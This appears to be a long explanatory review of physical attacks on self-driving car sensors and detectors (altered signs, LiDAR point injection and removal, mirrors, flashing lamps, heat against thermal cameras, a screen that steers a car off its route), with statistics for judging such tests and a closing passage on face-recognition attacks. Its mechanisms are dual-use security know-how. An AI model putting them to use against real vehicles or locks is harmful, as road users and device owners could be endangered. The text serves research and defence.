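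The researchers found the weakness in several sensors, in conventional matching algorithms and in neural networks. This suggests that the problem lies in matching the pictures rather than in any one network's weights, and that training on more examples of stripes would reduce the errors without fixing their cause. The researchers changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid settling on a wrong match, and modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns.

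The group tested its approach in simulations and with a real vehicle at the university's test site. The university's announcement names no manufacturer and gives no distances, speeds or number of runs. The researchers are due to present the full study at a computer security conference in November 2026. Until then, readers can't judge how often the attack would make a car brake, although the mechanism is well explained.

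### Checks that expose a weak demonstration

The sign experiments all report high success rates, but they counted different things.

| Attack | Camera and movement | Distance or position | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed speed signs (Morgulis and colleagues) | Production car at 30 to 70 km/h | Whole approach, different positions in the lane | The car reported the chosen limit, or its sign recognition froze |
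| Tape (McAfee) | Production cars with cruise control on | Approach to the sign | The car read 85 mph and accelerated |
| Edge patches (Ji and colleagues) | Phone, no car | 0.5 to 1.5 m, up to 15° to either side | A research model misread a cropped photograph |
| Generated pictures (Ma and colleagues) | Two production cars driving past | In front of the car or to the side | The false sign appeared on a display |
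| Near-infrared pattern (Zimmer and colleagues) | Separate camera, standing still or in a car at 10 and 30 km/h | 4 to 9 m standing, from 30 m moving | A research model gave the intended result for a frame |

Testing an attack on a stationary car makes the attack look more effective than it is. The sign stays sharp, the light hardly changes, and the tester can adjust the pattern until it works. The Harman team also found that some functions do not run when the car is stationary. Stationary tests can also overstate defences such as the shape-counting check, which worked much less well from a moving car.

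An attack tested from one viewing angle may work only from that angle. A better test covers the car's whole approach to the sign and includes an unaltered sign under the same conditions as a control. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect an object that isn't there, needs a different control, such as an ordinary advertisement of the same size and colours.

Showing only selected video frames can easily mislead a reader about how well an attack works. A car at 30 km/h covers 30 metres in 3.6 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second records 108 frames. If an attack hides the sign in 85% of them, the detector still finds it in about 16. The car might not register the sign if those 16 frames are scattered across the approach, but it probably would if they came in a row at the end. Testers should therefore publish the result for every frame in order, along with the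 percentage.

The number of runs also matters. If an attack works in ten out of ten independent runs, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%, because an attack with that rate would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten passes by the same car on the same afternoon are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

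## Attacking the sensors with light, heat and reflections

An attacker can also interfere with how a sensor measures, without altering signs or roads. LiDAR is an obvious target because it detects reflections of its own light, and a simple receiver cannot distinguish these from other light. Thermal cameras, and ordinary cameras that merge several exposures, have different weaknesses.

### Adding and removing LiDAR points

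In the time *t* that a LiDAR measures for each pulse, the light travels to the object and back, so the distance is half of what the light covers:

*d* = *c* · *t* / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. A reflection from a car 30 metres ahead arrives after 200 nanoseconds. If the sensor instead registers a false return 100 nanoseconds later, it places the point 15 metres farther away, at 45 metres.

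An attacker with a laser at the roadside can choose where a false point appears to a car's lidar by choosing when to fire. If he stands 40 metres away and fires only after each lidar pulse reaches him, the false point appears at 40 metres or beyond, because the pulse takes 133 nanoseconds to arrive and his reply takes another 133 to get back. To place the point nearer, he has to predict the next pulse and fire before it arrives. By repeating this in many directions, he can build a cloud of points shaped like a car or a wall. Making false objects appear in this way is known as point injection.

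In point removal, the corresponding hiding attack, the attacker's pulse must be stronger than the real reflection so that it overwrites the measurement. The attack works even if the points only move to random distances instead of vanishing, because a pedestrian then no longer forms a cluster that the software can recognise.

### Regular pulses, random pulses and brute force

Early LiDARs fire in a regular pattern, so an attacker can synchronise a laser with them. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first attacks injected a few hundred points, while one from 2024 could alter 99% of the points in an 83° sector, or about 7,000. An attacker may need far fewer, since *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 1,000 points arranged as a wall triggered emergency braking.

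Makers can defend against synchronisation by varying the timing of the pulses. If each pulse comes up to 100 nanoseconds early or late, the false points from an attacker who expects a regular rhythm are scattered over 30 metres of depth instead of forming a wall. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists random timing for five of six newer LiDARs, but for none of three Velodyne models from 2016 and 2017. Makers can also use pulse fingerprinting, which gives the sensor's pulses a recognisable signature so that the sensor can reject returns without it.

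Randomizing when the sensor fires does not stop high-frequency removal, in which the attacker's laser fires so rapidly that some of its pulses fall into every measurement. The attack can remove almost all points in an 80° sector. The attacker cannot control where the false points land, so the attack produces noise and cannot be used to fake a car. Nagata and colleagues consider pulse signatures a promising defence against both removal and injection.

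A 2025 version of the attack fires only while the sensor is scanning the target. This makes some timing necessary again, because the attack starts only if the attacker's receiver detects the LiDAR's pulses. In the measurements that Zhang and colleagues use, it removed 97 to 100% of the points in sectors up to 40° wide and 90% in sectors of 50° and 60°. A 20° sector was enough to remove every point from a vehicle. At a distance of 20 metres, such a sector is about 7 metres wide, so the attacker doesn't have to position it very precisely over the target, but does have to keep the beam on a small moving sensor.

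### ATLAS and the detectors that see phantom cars

Researchers had mostly tried these attacks on detectors that were several years old. Zhang and colleagues built the ATLAS benchmark to test newer ones. They took 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from Waymo's public dataset and made twelve altered versions, with more than 460,000 point clouds in total.

Six versions contain a phantom car 15 to 20 metres ahead, made of 100 to 1,000 points copied from recordings of real cars. The phantom either keeps a constant distance from the moving vehicle or stays in one place like a parked car. The other six versions remove points from a sector 10° to 60° wide around a real vehicle. The attack runs for 3.2 seconds, pauses for 3.2 seconds and repeats.

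The team tested nine detectors. The table gives results for six of them, with the largest stationary phantoms and with the widest removal sector. Accuracy is mean average precision on unaltered data.

| Detector | Scans it combines | Accuracy | Phantom cars detected | Real vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet, which also uses cameras | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
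| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Detectors that did better in normal driving tended to miss fewer vehicles under attack but to detect more phantoms. Their advantage against removal attacks depends on some points remaining, and the 60° attack leaves about a tenth of them. When a 20° attack removed every point, all nine detectors missed at least 94% of the vehicles.

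The benchmark counts a vehicle as missed unless the predicted box overlaps the real one by at least 70%. A car would probably still brake for a box that is slightly off, so the share of dangerous misses may be lower. The injection attack barely changes ordinary accuracy. PTT scored 74.9 with and without the phantoms, even though it detected half of them, because one extra car has little effect on an average over all objects. A maker who looks only at that score would not notice the problem.

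Zhang and colleagues blame a common training method for the phantoms. To give a detector more examples, developers copy cars from one recorded scene and paste them into others, sometimes where a real LiDAR could not have seen them. A detector trained this way learns to accept pasted cars, and an injected phantom is much like one. The evidence is indirect. When the team gave one detector a memory of which parts of the scene had been occupied, it helped against removal attacks but made injection attacks succeed slightly more often. If the problem were only a lack of memory, adding it should have helped against both.

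Even detectors that combine several scans depend mostly on the latest one. In a removal test with the four-scan CenterPoint, altering only the newest scan hid the vehicle about 47% of the time, and altering all four hid it about 90% of the time. Altering the three older scans but not the newest hid it only about 15% of the time. An attacker therefore has to keep the laser on the sensor, because the detector recovers quickly once it receives a clean scan. The team simulated all these attacks and has not yet checked the ranking of the detectors with a real laser.

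### Making a vehicle lose its place

A self-driving vehicle also uses LiDAR to work out where it is. It compares the current point cloud with a map or earlier scans and looks for the shift and rotation that best align them, a process called scan matching. According to estimates used by Nagata and colleagues, a position error of 0.29 metres on a local road, or 0.74 metres on a highway, is enough to put a car on the lane line.

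Scan matching tolerates many missing or false points, so attacks at random places usually fail. They can succeed where the position estimate depends on a few objects. Between two long, smooth walls, for instance, the points on the walls show how far the vehicle is from each side but not how far along it has travelled. If a single post provides that information, an attacker only has to change the points on the post.

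*SLAMSpoof* finds such places from the mathematics of scan matching. The software repeatedly corrects its estimated position by:

*δT* = *H*⁻¹*b*, where *H* = Σ *Jᵢ*ᵀ*Jᵢ*

For each point *i*, *Jᵢ* measures how much its mismatch changes when the estimated position changes, and *b* combines the mismatches of all points. If *H* is close to zero in some direction, as it is along the walls when the post is missing, dividing by it turns a small mismatch into a large error. Nagata and colleagues look for the points that contribute most in the weakest direction. A place is vulnerable if these points are close enough together for one laser to reach them all.

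In simulation, a removal attack from the position their method chose caused an average error of 14.1 metres, compared with 1.1 metres from random positions. They then attacked a small ground vehicle whose LiDAR range they had limited to 50 metres. Across three localisation programs, removal shifted the calculated position by 4.2 to 8.4 metres, and injection shifted it by 2.8 to 4.8 metres. The paper's headline figure of at least 4.2 metres for all three programs therefore applies only to removal. Injection was less effective than in simulation because the equipment could alter only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers.

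The vehicle had no other sensor for finding its position, and the attack depended on open surroundings. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, addresses both weaknesses. It injects a flat wall or a corner instead of a curved wall, so that all the false points pull the position estimate in the same direction, and it moves the wall towards or away from the sensor. Scan matching ignores pairs of points that are more than a set distance apart, so the wall has to move slightly less than that distance between scans. With a limit of 1 metre, the error was largest when the wall moved at 9.8 metres per second, and halving the limit halved that speed.

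In simulated attacks at 100 places on each of three courses, the moving wall caused errors of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary curved wall. Indoors, with a real laser and an early type of LiDAR, the success rate was close to 100% over 100 trials. These trials were repeated runs of the software on recorded data, so they are weaker evidence than 100 separate attacks would be.

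Two of the three programs already combined LiDAR with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. A laser cannot affect this sensor, but the attack still defeated both programs. The team's defence, ISD-SLAM, calculates the vehicle's movement from the inertial sensors alone and compares its direction and speed with the LiDAR result. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the program discards the LiDAR position, continues on inertial data and restarts scan matching after the attack.

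In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the attacks. But it cannot replace LiDAR for long, because inertial errors grow with time. An uncorrected acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after ten seconds. Wheel sensors can slow this growth. The team also found it hard to choose the threshold and weights without knowing the route in advance.

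### Mirrors

An attacker can use a mirror instead of a laser. Random timing and fingerprinting cannot reject the mirror's reflections because they come from the sensor's own pulses. If a pulse bounces off a mirror 5 metres away and hits a wall 7 metres from the mirror, it returns by the same path. The sensor calculates the position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places a point 12 metres away, behind the mirror. If the mirror sends the pulse towards the sky, nothing returns and the sensor fails to detect whatever is behind the mirror.

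*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) tested both effects on an electric car running Autoware, an open-source driving program. For the hiding attack, the researchers put a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror in front of a traffic cone 4 metres from the stationary car. The cone vanished from the point cloud at all four mirror angles they tried, and Autoware marked the space as free. But a camera could see the mirror standing in the road.

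The appearing attack used mirrors placed at the corner of a junction. Autoware, using CenterPoint, one of the detectors in ATLAS, labelled the reflection a car with 65% confidence when there were four mirror tiles and 74% when there were six. When the car drove itself towards the mirrors at 8 km/h, it stopped for the phantom. It stopped before the turn when the mirrors were at 60°, but at 30° the phantom appeared only a few metres away and the car braked abruptly. In a simulation at just over 25 km/h, the car was hit from behind by a following car, which had only a basic program for keeping its distance.

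The researchers tested only in clear, dry weather and with one family of rotating LiDARs. Rain on a mirror could weaken the effect or make it less predictable.

### Flashing light and tape against cameras

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges several pictures taken with different exposure times so that both bright and dark parts of a scene remain visible. The merging software is designed for light that stays the same throughout. In one commercial sensor, the exposures last about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. A flashing lamp may light up several times during the longest exposure and not at all during the shortest, which makes the pictures inconsistent with each other.

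In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) tried this on eight cameras, and the results varied widely. A security camera and a phone often produced very dark pictures, while two other cameras produced brighter ones. Of the phone's frames, 50.0% were at least 80% darker than pictures taken under a steady light, as were 33.7% of the security camera's.

These figures are inflated because they compare the picture under attack with one taken under steady light. In one test of the security camera, the median brightness was 11.2 without any added light, 68.2 under the steady light and 9.0 under attack. By this measure, the unlit picture would also count as more than 80% darker. With a camera that did not use HDR, 27 to 30% of frames still darkened by at least half, so HDR merging cannot explain the whole effect.

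The team also tested the comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source program OpenPilot, in a stationary car with the lamp 3 metres away. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23.0% of frames, and the display stopped showing a planned path. Domeke and colleagues do not claim to know which part of the software caused this. The attack is hard to use on moving traffic because, in their simulations, it was weak by day and at night faded quickly beyond about 10 metres, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds.

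A camera could counter the attack by comparing the exposures before merging them. In a night-time test with three exposures, the team's program found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The median brightness error fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. These tests used the team's own merging software, because commercial cameras do not give access to the separate exposures.

An attacker who can touch the parked car can simply stick tape over a camera lens or LiDAR window. Tape on a lens is too close to be in focus, so it can blur or tint part of the picture but cannot make a fake sign appear in it. LiDAR light passes through the tape twice, on the way out and on the way back, so tape that lets through half the light each time leaves only a quarter of it. Distant or dark objects disappear first. The tape stays on the car and needs no aiming, but it also affects the same part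 of every frame, which makes it easier to detect than a brief flash.

### Heat against thermal cameras

Thermal cameras detect people and animals by their warmth, which is useful at night. They measure a wide range of temperatures and must compress it into a limited number of grey levels, a step called equalisation. Suppose a camera maps temperatures from 10 to 40 °C evenly onto 256 levels. A pedestrian whose clothes are 10 degrees warmer than the background then differs from it by 85 levels. If a source at 300 °C enters the picture and the camera stretches its scale to include it, the difference shrinks to 9 levels, and the pedestrian almost disappears. Real cameras use more complicated methods, but the basic weakness is the same.

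Sara Rampazzi's group, which also did the stripe experiments, tested three thermal cameras in *The Heat is On* (2026). Flaws in equalisation reduced the average precision of pedestrian detectors by 50%. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the detectors missed pedestrians in up to 100% of cases, and the attack created false obstacles in 91% of attempts.

Some of the false obstacles persisted for minutes after the attack ended. A thermal camera regularly corrects its own drift, and a heat source can distort this correction, leaving a ghost image after the source is gone. The attacker can leave before the car reacts. The University of Florida (2026) identifies the lens as a third weak point and notes that heat sources already in the surroundings can cause the same errors. Makers therefore have a reason to fix these flaws even if they consider an attack unlikely. The group proposes and tests three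 processing methods that suppress the false patterns.

### What the attacker has to manage

| Attack | Equipment and aim | Knowledge | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser against localisation (Nagata and colleagues) | A laser that follows the sensor, at up to 50 m | The route and the type of LiDAR; for the moving wall, also its scan pattern | A small ground vehicle outdoors; a sensor set-up indoors |
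| Mirrors (Yahia and colleagues) | Mirrors set at the right angle beforehand | Where the car will pass and roughly where its LiDAR sits | A car at up to 8 km/h |
| Flashing light (Domeke and colleagues) | A lamp pointed almost straight at the camera | That the camera merges exposures | A stationary car |
| Heat (*The Heat is On*) | A heat source with controlled temperature, position, shape and duration | How the camera processes its images | A car at up to 40 km/h |

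None of these attackers needs access to the vehicle's software. The thermal attack seems to require the most preparation, since the slides for *The Heat is On* assume that the attacker knows the particular camera's processing, which they could study by buying a camera of the same type. Lasers take the most skill to use during the attack. Mirrors are the easiest to obtain, at about $60 for the whole set, but they have to stand in plain view.

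### How far a second sensor helps

Guesmi and Shafique write that sensor fusion rests on the assumption that at least one sensor will be reliable under most conditions. The car still has to decide which sensor to trust when they disagree. If it brakes whenever either the camera or the LiDAR reports an obstacle, an attacker must fool both sensors to hide a real obstacle but only one to create a phantom. If it brakes only when both agree, phantoms become much harder to create, but any pedestrian whom either sensor misses is in danger, even without an attack. A cautious maker will prefer the first rule, which leaves its cars vulnerable to phantoms.

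Many systems have no such explicit rule and let a neural network combine the data. LoGoNet, the detector in ATLAS that uses both cameras and LiDAR, detected 37% of the largest stationary phantoms, although the attack had put nothing in the camera images. When the attack removed every LiDAR point from a 20° sector, LoGoNet missed almost all the target vehicles, even though it still had the camera images. This is only one network, but it evidently relied on LiDAR too much for the cameras to correct the errors. The thermal attack cut the precision of systems that combined thermal and ordinary images by 45%, nearly as much as it did for detectors that used thermal images alone.

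Comparing sensors before combining them looks more promising. The localisation programs that blended LiDAR and inertial data failed, while ISD-SLAM, which kept the two apart and compared them, detected nearly all the simulated attacks. Comparison is harder for obstacles because sensors often disagree even when none is under attack. At night a camera may miss a pedestrian whom the LiDAR detects correctly, and a program that dismissed the LiDAR detection as a phantom would cause an accident.

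Yahia and colleagues suggest a thermal camera as a further check for mirrors. In their pictures, the mirror was visibly cooler than the road and the phantom car gave off no heat. On a hot day the contrast could disappear. An attacker could also use a heat source against the thermal camera, but both attacks would then have to work at the same moment. They also suggest that a car should slow down and wait for later measurements when its sensors disagree. This would make a collision less likely, but an attacker who only wants to hold up traffic would still succeed.

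## Judging whether the whole vehicle was misled

A false reading from a sensor or model matters on the road only if the rest of the car acts on it. The most direct test is to try a published attack on commercially available cars. In a 2025 study for the NDSS security conference, Wang and colleagues did this with three methods for hiding traffic signs, and most of the attacks failed.

### Thirty combinations on a parking roof

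Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Under an agreement with the makers, they disclosed only that the four were among these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. For each pair, the team printed stickers from three methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, and computed each on two public detectors, giving 30 combinations in total. All three methods had already produced printed patterns that transferred between detection models, but their code was unpublished, so the team had to rebuild it.

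The tests took place in afternoon sun on the roof of a parking structure. The car started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away to detect it, and drove past at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack counted as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or while it passed a speed limit sign. Unaltered signs appeared on the display every time.

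| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that hid the sign from a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. Both successes involved the stop sign and the one car that recognised both types of sign. FTE had the best transfer rate in its original paper and had even fooled an unnamed production car, but it failed on all four cars here. Transfer between research models is evidently a poor guide to which car an attack will fool.

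The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% has more than one cause. The original papers mostly counted misread video frames on research models, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches by production cars. The low speed limit on the roof may also have helped the cars detect the sign. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so a slow car's camera has far more chances to detect the sign. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore work at normal speed.

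### How the team found the sign memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, long enough for ordinary tracking to drop the sign, and then drove the car past where the sign had been.

Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory in every run. They displayed a stored speed limit as they passed the spot where the sign had been, and they kept a stored stop sign on the display until they passed that spot. The fourth car lost the stop sign from memory every time.

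The team thinks this memory is a major reason the hiding attacks failed, since one clear view of the sign defeats them. But memory does not explain the differences between the four cars. The car that forgot signs resisted all six combinations tried on it, and the only car fooled did remember signs. Some of the attack patterns probably failed to transfer to the cars' models.

### Scoring the whole approach

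Wang and colleagues propose two formulas that estimate system-level success from tests on a model:

SysHA = ∏ *fᵢ*^(*d*/*nvt*) for hiding attacks

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − *fᵢ*)^(*d*/*nvt*) for appearing attacks

Here *d* is the distance from which the model can detect an unaltered sign. This distance is divided into *n* equal stretches, and *fᵢ* is the share of frames in stretch *i* in which the attack succeeds. The car drives at speed *v* and needs time *t* to store a sign. It covers *vt* metres in that time, so each stretch contains *d*/*nvt* moments at which it could store the sign. The symbol ∏ means the results for all stretches are multiplied together.

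With ten such moments, as in the earlier example, a hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each moment works on 35% of approaches. An appearing attack that succeeds 10% of the time at each moment works on 65% of approaches (1 − 0.9¹⁰), nearly twice as many.

This calculation assumes independence, meaning that the result at one moment doesn't help predict the result at the next. On a real approach, the light, the print and the car's model stay the same, so successes tend to cluster, as do failures. If every moment in an approach had the same result, the hiding attack would work on 90% of approaches and the appearing attack on 10%. The true figures probably lie between these and the ones calculated by assuming independence. In the roof tests, each combination either always worked or never did, which suggests that the moments were far from independent.

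With the new formulas, the three hiding methods look much weaker, even in white-box tests. SIB's success rate falls from 87.1% to 45.1%, RP2's from 56.8% to 6.6% and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. These are averages over several speeds and, because nobody outside the makers knows how quickly the cars store a sign, over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second. The results depend heavily on *t*. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if the car needs a full second, but only about 2% if it needs half a second.

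The formulas can also reverse which attack ranks higher. In white-box tests, SIB's hiding pattern succeeded in about three times as many frames as its appearing pattern. With memory included, the predicted success rate is 87.6% for the appearing pattern and 45.1% for the hiding pattern. Ma and colleagues reported high success with generated pictures on two production cars, which fits this prediction.

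A defence against hiding attacks therefore only has to work once during an approach, while a defence against appearing attacks must work at every moment. For attacks that turn one sign into another, Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If it does, the attacker must fool the car at close range; otherwise, the first reading from far away decides the result.

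### What three runs can prove

Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37% (the one-sided 95% lower bound, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Ten successes in ten runs raise that bound to 74%. Likewise, three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. To show at the same confidence level that an attack works at least 90% of the time, a tester needs 29 successes without a failure.

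Pooling the runs for each car helps somewhat. Three of the cars resisted every attack, in 18 runs each. If all the patterns tried on one of these cars had the same chance of success, that chance would be at most about 15%. But their chances probably differed, because the patterns came from different methods.

Wang and colleagues defend their three runs by noting that earlier tests on production cars used only one. They add that standard significance tests don't work when every run gives the same result, and that the model has many chances to detect the sign during each approach. The bounds above avoid the problem with significance tests because they don't require the results to vary. The repeated chances within each approach are better evidence, but they all involve the same light and print, so they cannot replace runs on other days.

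Time was the main constraint. Three runs with each of 14 signs took more than two hours per car, and the team estimates that 30 runs with each would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change. Repeating only the two successful combinations would be faster. At the same pace, 29 runs of each would take about three hours, which the team could spread over several afternoons.

The team also overstates its results when it claims they apply to at least 33.2% of sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all sales by five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

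### From a missed detection to a missed stop

The roof tests ended at the display. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) had already used a simulator to test whether a car would run a stop sign, in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They filmed altered signs outdoors from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. In the simulator, they removed detections at the same rates and passed the rest to a tracker, a planner and a controller. The simulated car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times for each setting, and never ran the sign.

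At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames when it was 15 to 20 metres away. The tracker was therefore already following the sign by the time the car had to brake.

The strongest attack's model-level success rate of 71.2% is misleading because it averages over all distances, including those beyond 25 metres, where the detector could not find even an unaltered sign. Applying the same calculation to the study's measurements for the unaltered sign gives a success rate of 66.4%.

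The simulation may be too favourable to the car, because it removed detections at random within each stretch. Real misses may occur in long runs, which a tracker handles less well. The researchers also showed that an attacker can adapt by designing the patterns for the distances that matter for braking and for the sign's apparent size at those distances. This raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70%.

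Other errors have to pass through more stages before they can cause a crash. In their 2025 survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues draw a graph of these stages for each type of attack, showing how a sensor error could lead to a crash and what would have to be true at every step. The main conditions are how precisely the attacker controls the error, how many consecutive frames it lasts, and how near the car it appears. Two specialists built each graph by hand from published work. The graphs show whether a path is plausible, but give no probabilities.

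To get past the fusion stage, a false reading has to outweigh the readings from the other sensors. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, researchers had tested only 4 against a system with sensor fusion. It is unknown whether a second sensor would have stopped the other 55.

Tracking protects real objects from hiding attacks by bridging short gaps in detection, but it can also turn a flickering false object into a lasting one. In an experiment on recorded driving data, the researchers disrupted the tracking of a nearby car without hiding it, by switching its label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and started a new track for a motorcycle, which was too short for the next program to predict where that vehicle would go.

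Planning often depends on details that research systems leave out. Apollo, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, uses a neural network to predict another vehicle's path only when that vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It does not predict paths for stationary objects, so a published attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out would fail against Apollo, according to the survey.

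The car's own safety functions and the driver are the last safeguards. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated both with the driver-assistance program OpenPilot. They inserted errors directly into the network's output, such as a wrong distance to the car ahead, and made them as large as those earlier patches had caused. Their results therefore show what happens once a patch has fooled the model, but not how often a patch would fool it.

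OpenPilot was highly vulnerable. Emergency braking was much more useful when it had its own sensor, because braking that relies on the misled camera misjudges distance in the same way. Steering errors were harder to correct, though very alert drivers prevented noticeably more accidents. The simulated driver normally took 2.5 seconds to react, and a car at 50 mph travels 56 metres in that time.

### Simulation, test track and public road

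Simulation allows hundreds of runs and harmless crashes, but its results depend on how well it imitates cameras, light and other traffic. On a closed track the car and the light are real, but tests are slow and usually few. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), which did not include attacks, evaluated one driving program thoroughly in simulation. It then tested a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln MKZ on a track, but only to demonstrate the method, because resources were limited.

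Testing attacks on a track also requires people to keep the tests safe. For the experiments in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the team had permission to use closed roads in an industrial park. One person operated the car, another held a remote emergency brake and watched for pedestrians, and a third handled the attack.

*DisorientLiDAR* (2025) reports very similar results for one localisation attack when tested on recorded data, in driving software and in a physical test. It concludes that makers should not rely on simulation alone. That advice is sensible, but these results are evidence against it, since recorded data alone would have given the right answer for this attack.

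A middle course is to connect a real car to a simulated scene. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that can run the same attack first on software, then on the car's hardware, and finally on a whole vehicle. The platform supports five commercial car models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Xiaomi SU7, and can record how often a human driver takes over. The paper reports no attack success rates for these cars.

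Nobody can responsibly attack cars in public traffic, so evidence from public roads comes mainly from accidents. These accidents show that a failure can happen in real driving, but investigators have to separate the car's error from the driver's.

### End-to-end driving networks and robotaxis

Most of this evidence concerns cars with separate programs for detection, tracking and planning. Tesla moved its Full Self-Driving software to an end-to-end network with version 12 in 2024 and used one in its first robotaxi trials in Austin, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). An end-to-end car may have no separate tracker to discard a brief error, so the failures on the parking roof are weak evidence of how it would respond.

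No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to involve a physical attack on a production end-to-end network or a working robotaxi. *AD²* (2026) notes that very few studies, even of research networks, let the attacked car's actions affect what it sees next.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, did run such a test. Their attack, JackZebra, tries to lead a car to a different destination without a crash. The attacker drives in front of the victim, with a screen and a camera on the back of his car. Before the drive, he computes one pattern for each of several steering directions. During the drive, his software measures how far the victim is from the attacker's route and displays the pattern that should steer it back to that route. At a red light the screen goes blank so the victim stops normally.

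In simulation, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each of two driving networks. After the pattern changed, the networks steered in the intended direction only 73% and 79% of the time, but the attack software could detect and correct each failure. The system-level success rate was therefore higher than that of the individual patterns, the opposite of the result with hidden signs. The physical test used a hobby-scale car indoors, with a phone as the screen. A full-size robotaxi has more sensors, and its operator might notice that it had left its route.

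*Off the Rails* (2026) tests patches on end-to-end planners using recorded drives, in which the car cannot respond to its own mistakes. In two of the tests, the random patches used for comparison had "attack success rates" of 44.78% and 55.22%, although they hardly changed the overall driving score, so a computed patch's success rate means little unless it is well above a random patch's.

### Rare successes in a large fleet

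Wang and colleagues conclude that existing hiding attacks are unlikely to affect commercial sign recognition in general. One reply is that even a rare success matters if enough cars pass the sign. If 5,000 cars pass an altered stop sign every day and the attack works on 1% of them, 50 cars a day miss the sign. If the drivers correct 99% of these errors, one car still runs the stop sign every two days.

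The 6.67% average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Cars of the same model usually run the same software, so an attack that reliably fools one may fool nearly all of them. An attacker can rent a common model, test patterns on it, and choose one that works, even if it fails on other models.

A rare failure can cause repeated accidents even without an attacker. *PaniCar* (2025) studies how flashing emergency lights can stop driver-assistance software from detecting a vehicle in the dark, and links this problem to 16 documented collisions between Teslas and emergency vehicles. A short test drive would probably not have revealed the problem. Driver inattention may also have contributed to the collisions, so they do not measure the software's failure rate.

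An attack that works across a large fleet is not necessarily dangerous. On the parking roof, the successful patterns only kept a stop sign from appearing on a display, and a driver could still see the real sign. The same error would matter much more in a robotaxi, which has no driver to correct it, but a robotaxi may also have maps and other sensors that these four cars did not use.

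## Testing face recognition on phones, locks and cameras

In a car, tracking, planning or perhaps a driver can stop a model's error before it causes harm. A phone or door lock has fewer safeguards. It unlocks if its face recognition system decides that the face matches the enrolled one and that a live person is in front of the camera.

### Matching and liveness

The list of numbers that a device stores for its owner's face at enrolment is called the template. If *f* is the network that turns a picture into such a list, and *d* measures the distance between two lists, the system accepts face *x* as the owner *y* when:

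*d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) < *τ*

A higher threshold *τ* lets in more strangers, and a lower one rejects the owner more often.

In *Invisible Mask* (2018), Zhou, Tang and colleagues use this comparison to separate two goals. In impersonation, the attacker changes his appearance until his face is within the threshold for matching a particular victim. To avoid recognition, he has to move far enough from his own template or stop the system from finding a face. Avoiding recognition is usually easier, because almost any large enough change will do. It helps someone hide from a camera that searches for wanted people, but it won't open a door lock.

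An attacker who holds up a good photograph of the owner has to defeat only the liveness check, because the photograph should match the template. An attacker wearing patterned glasses is a live person and has to defeat only the matching, while one wearing a mask has to defeat both.

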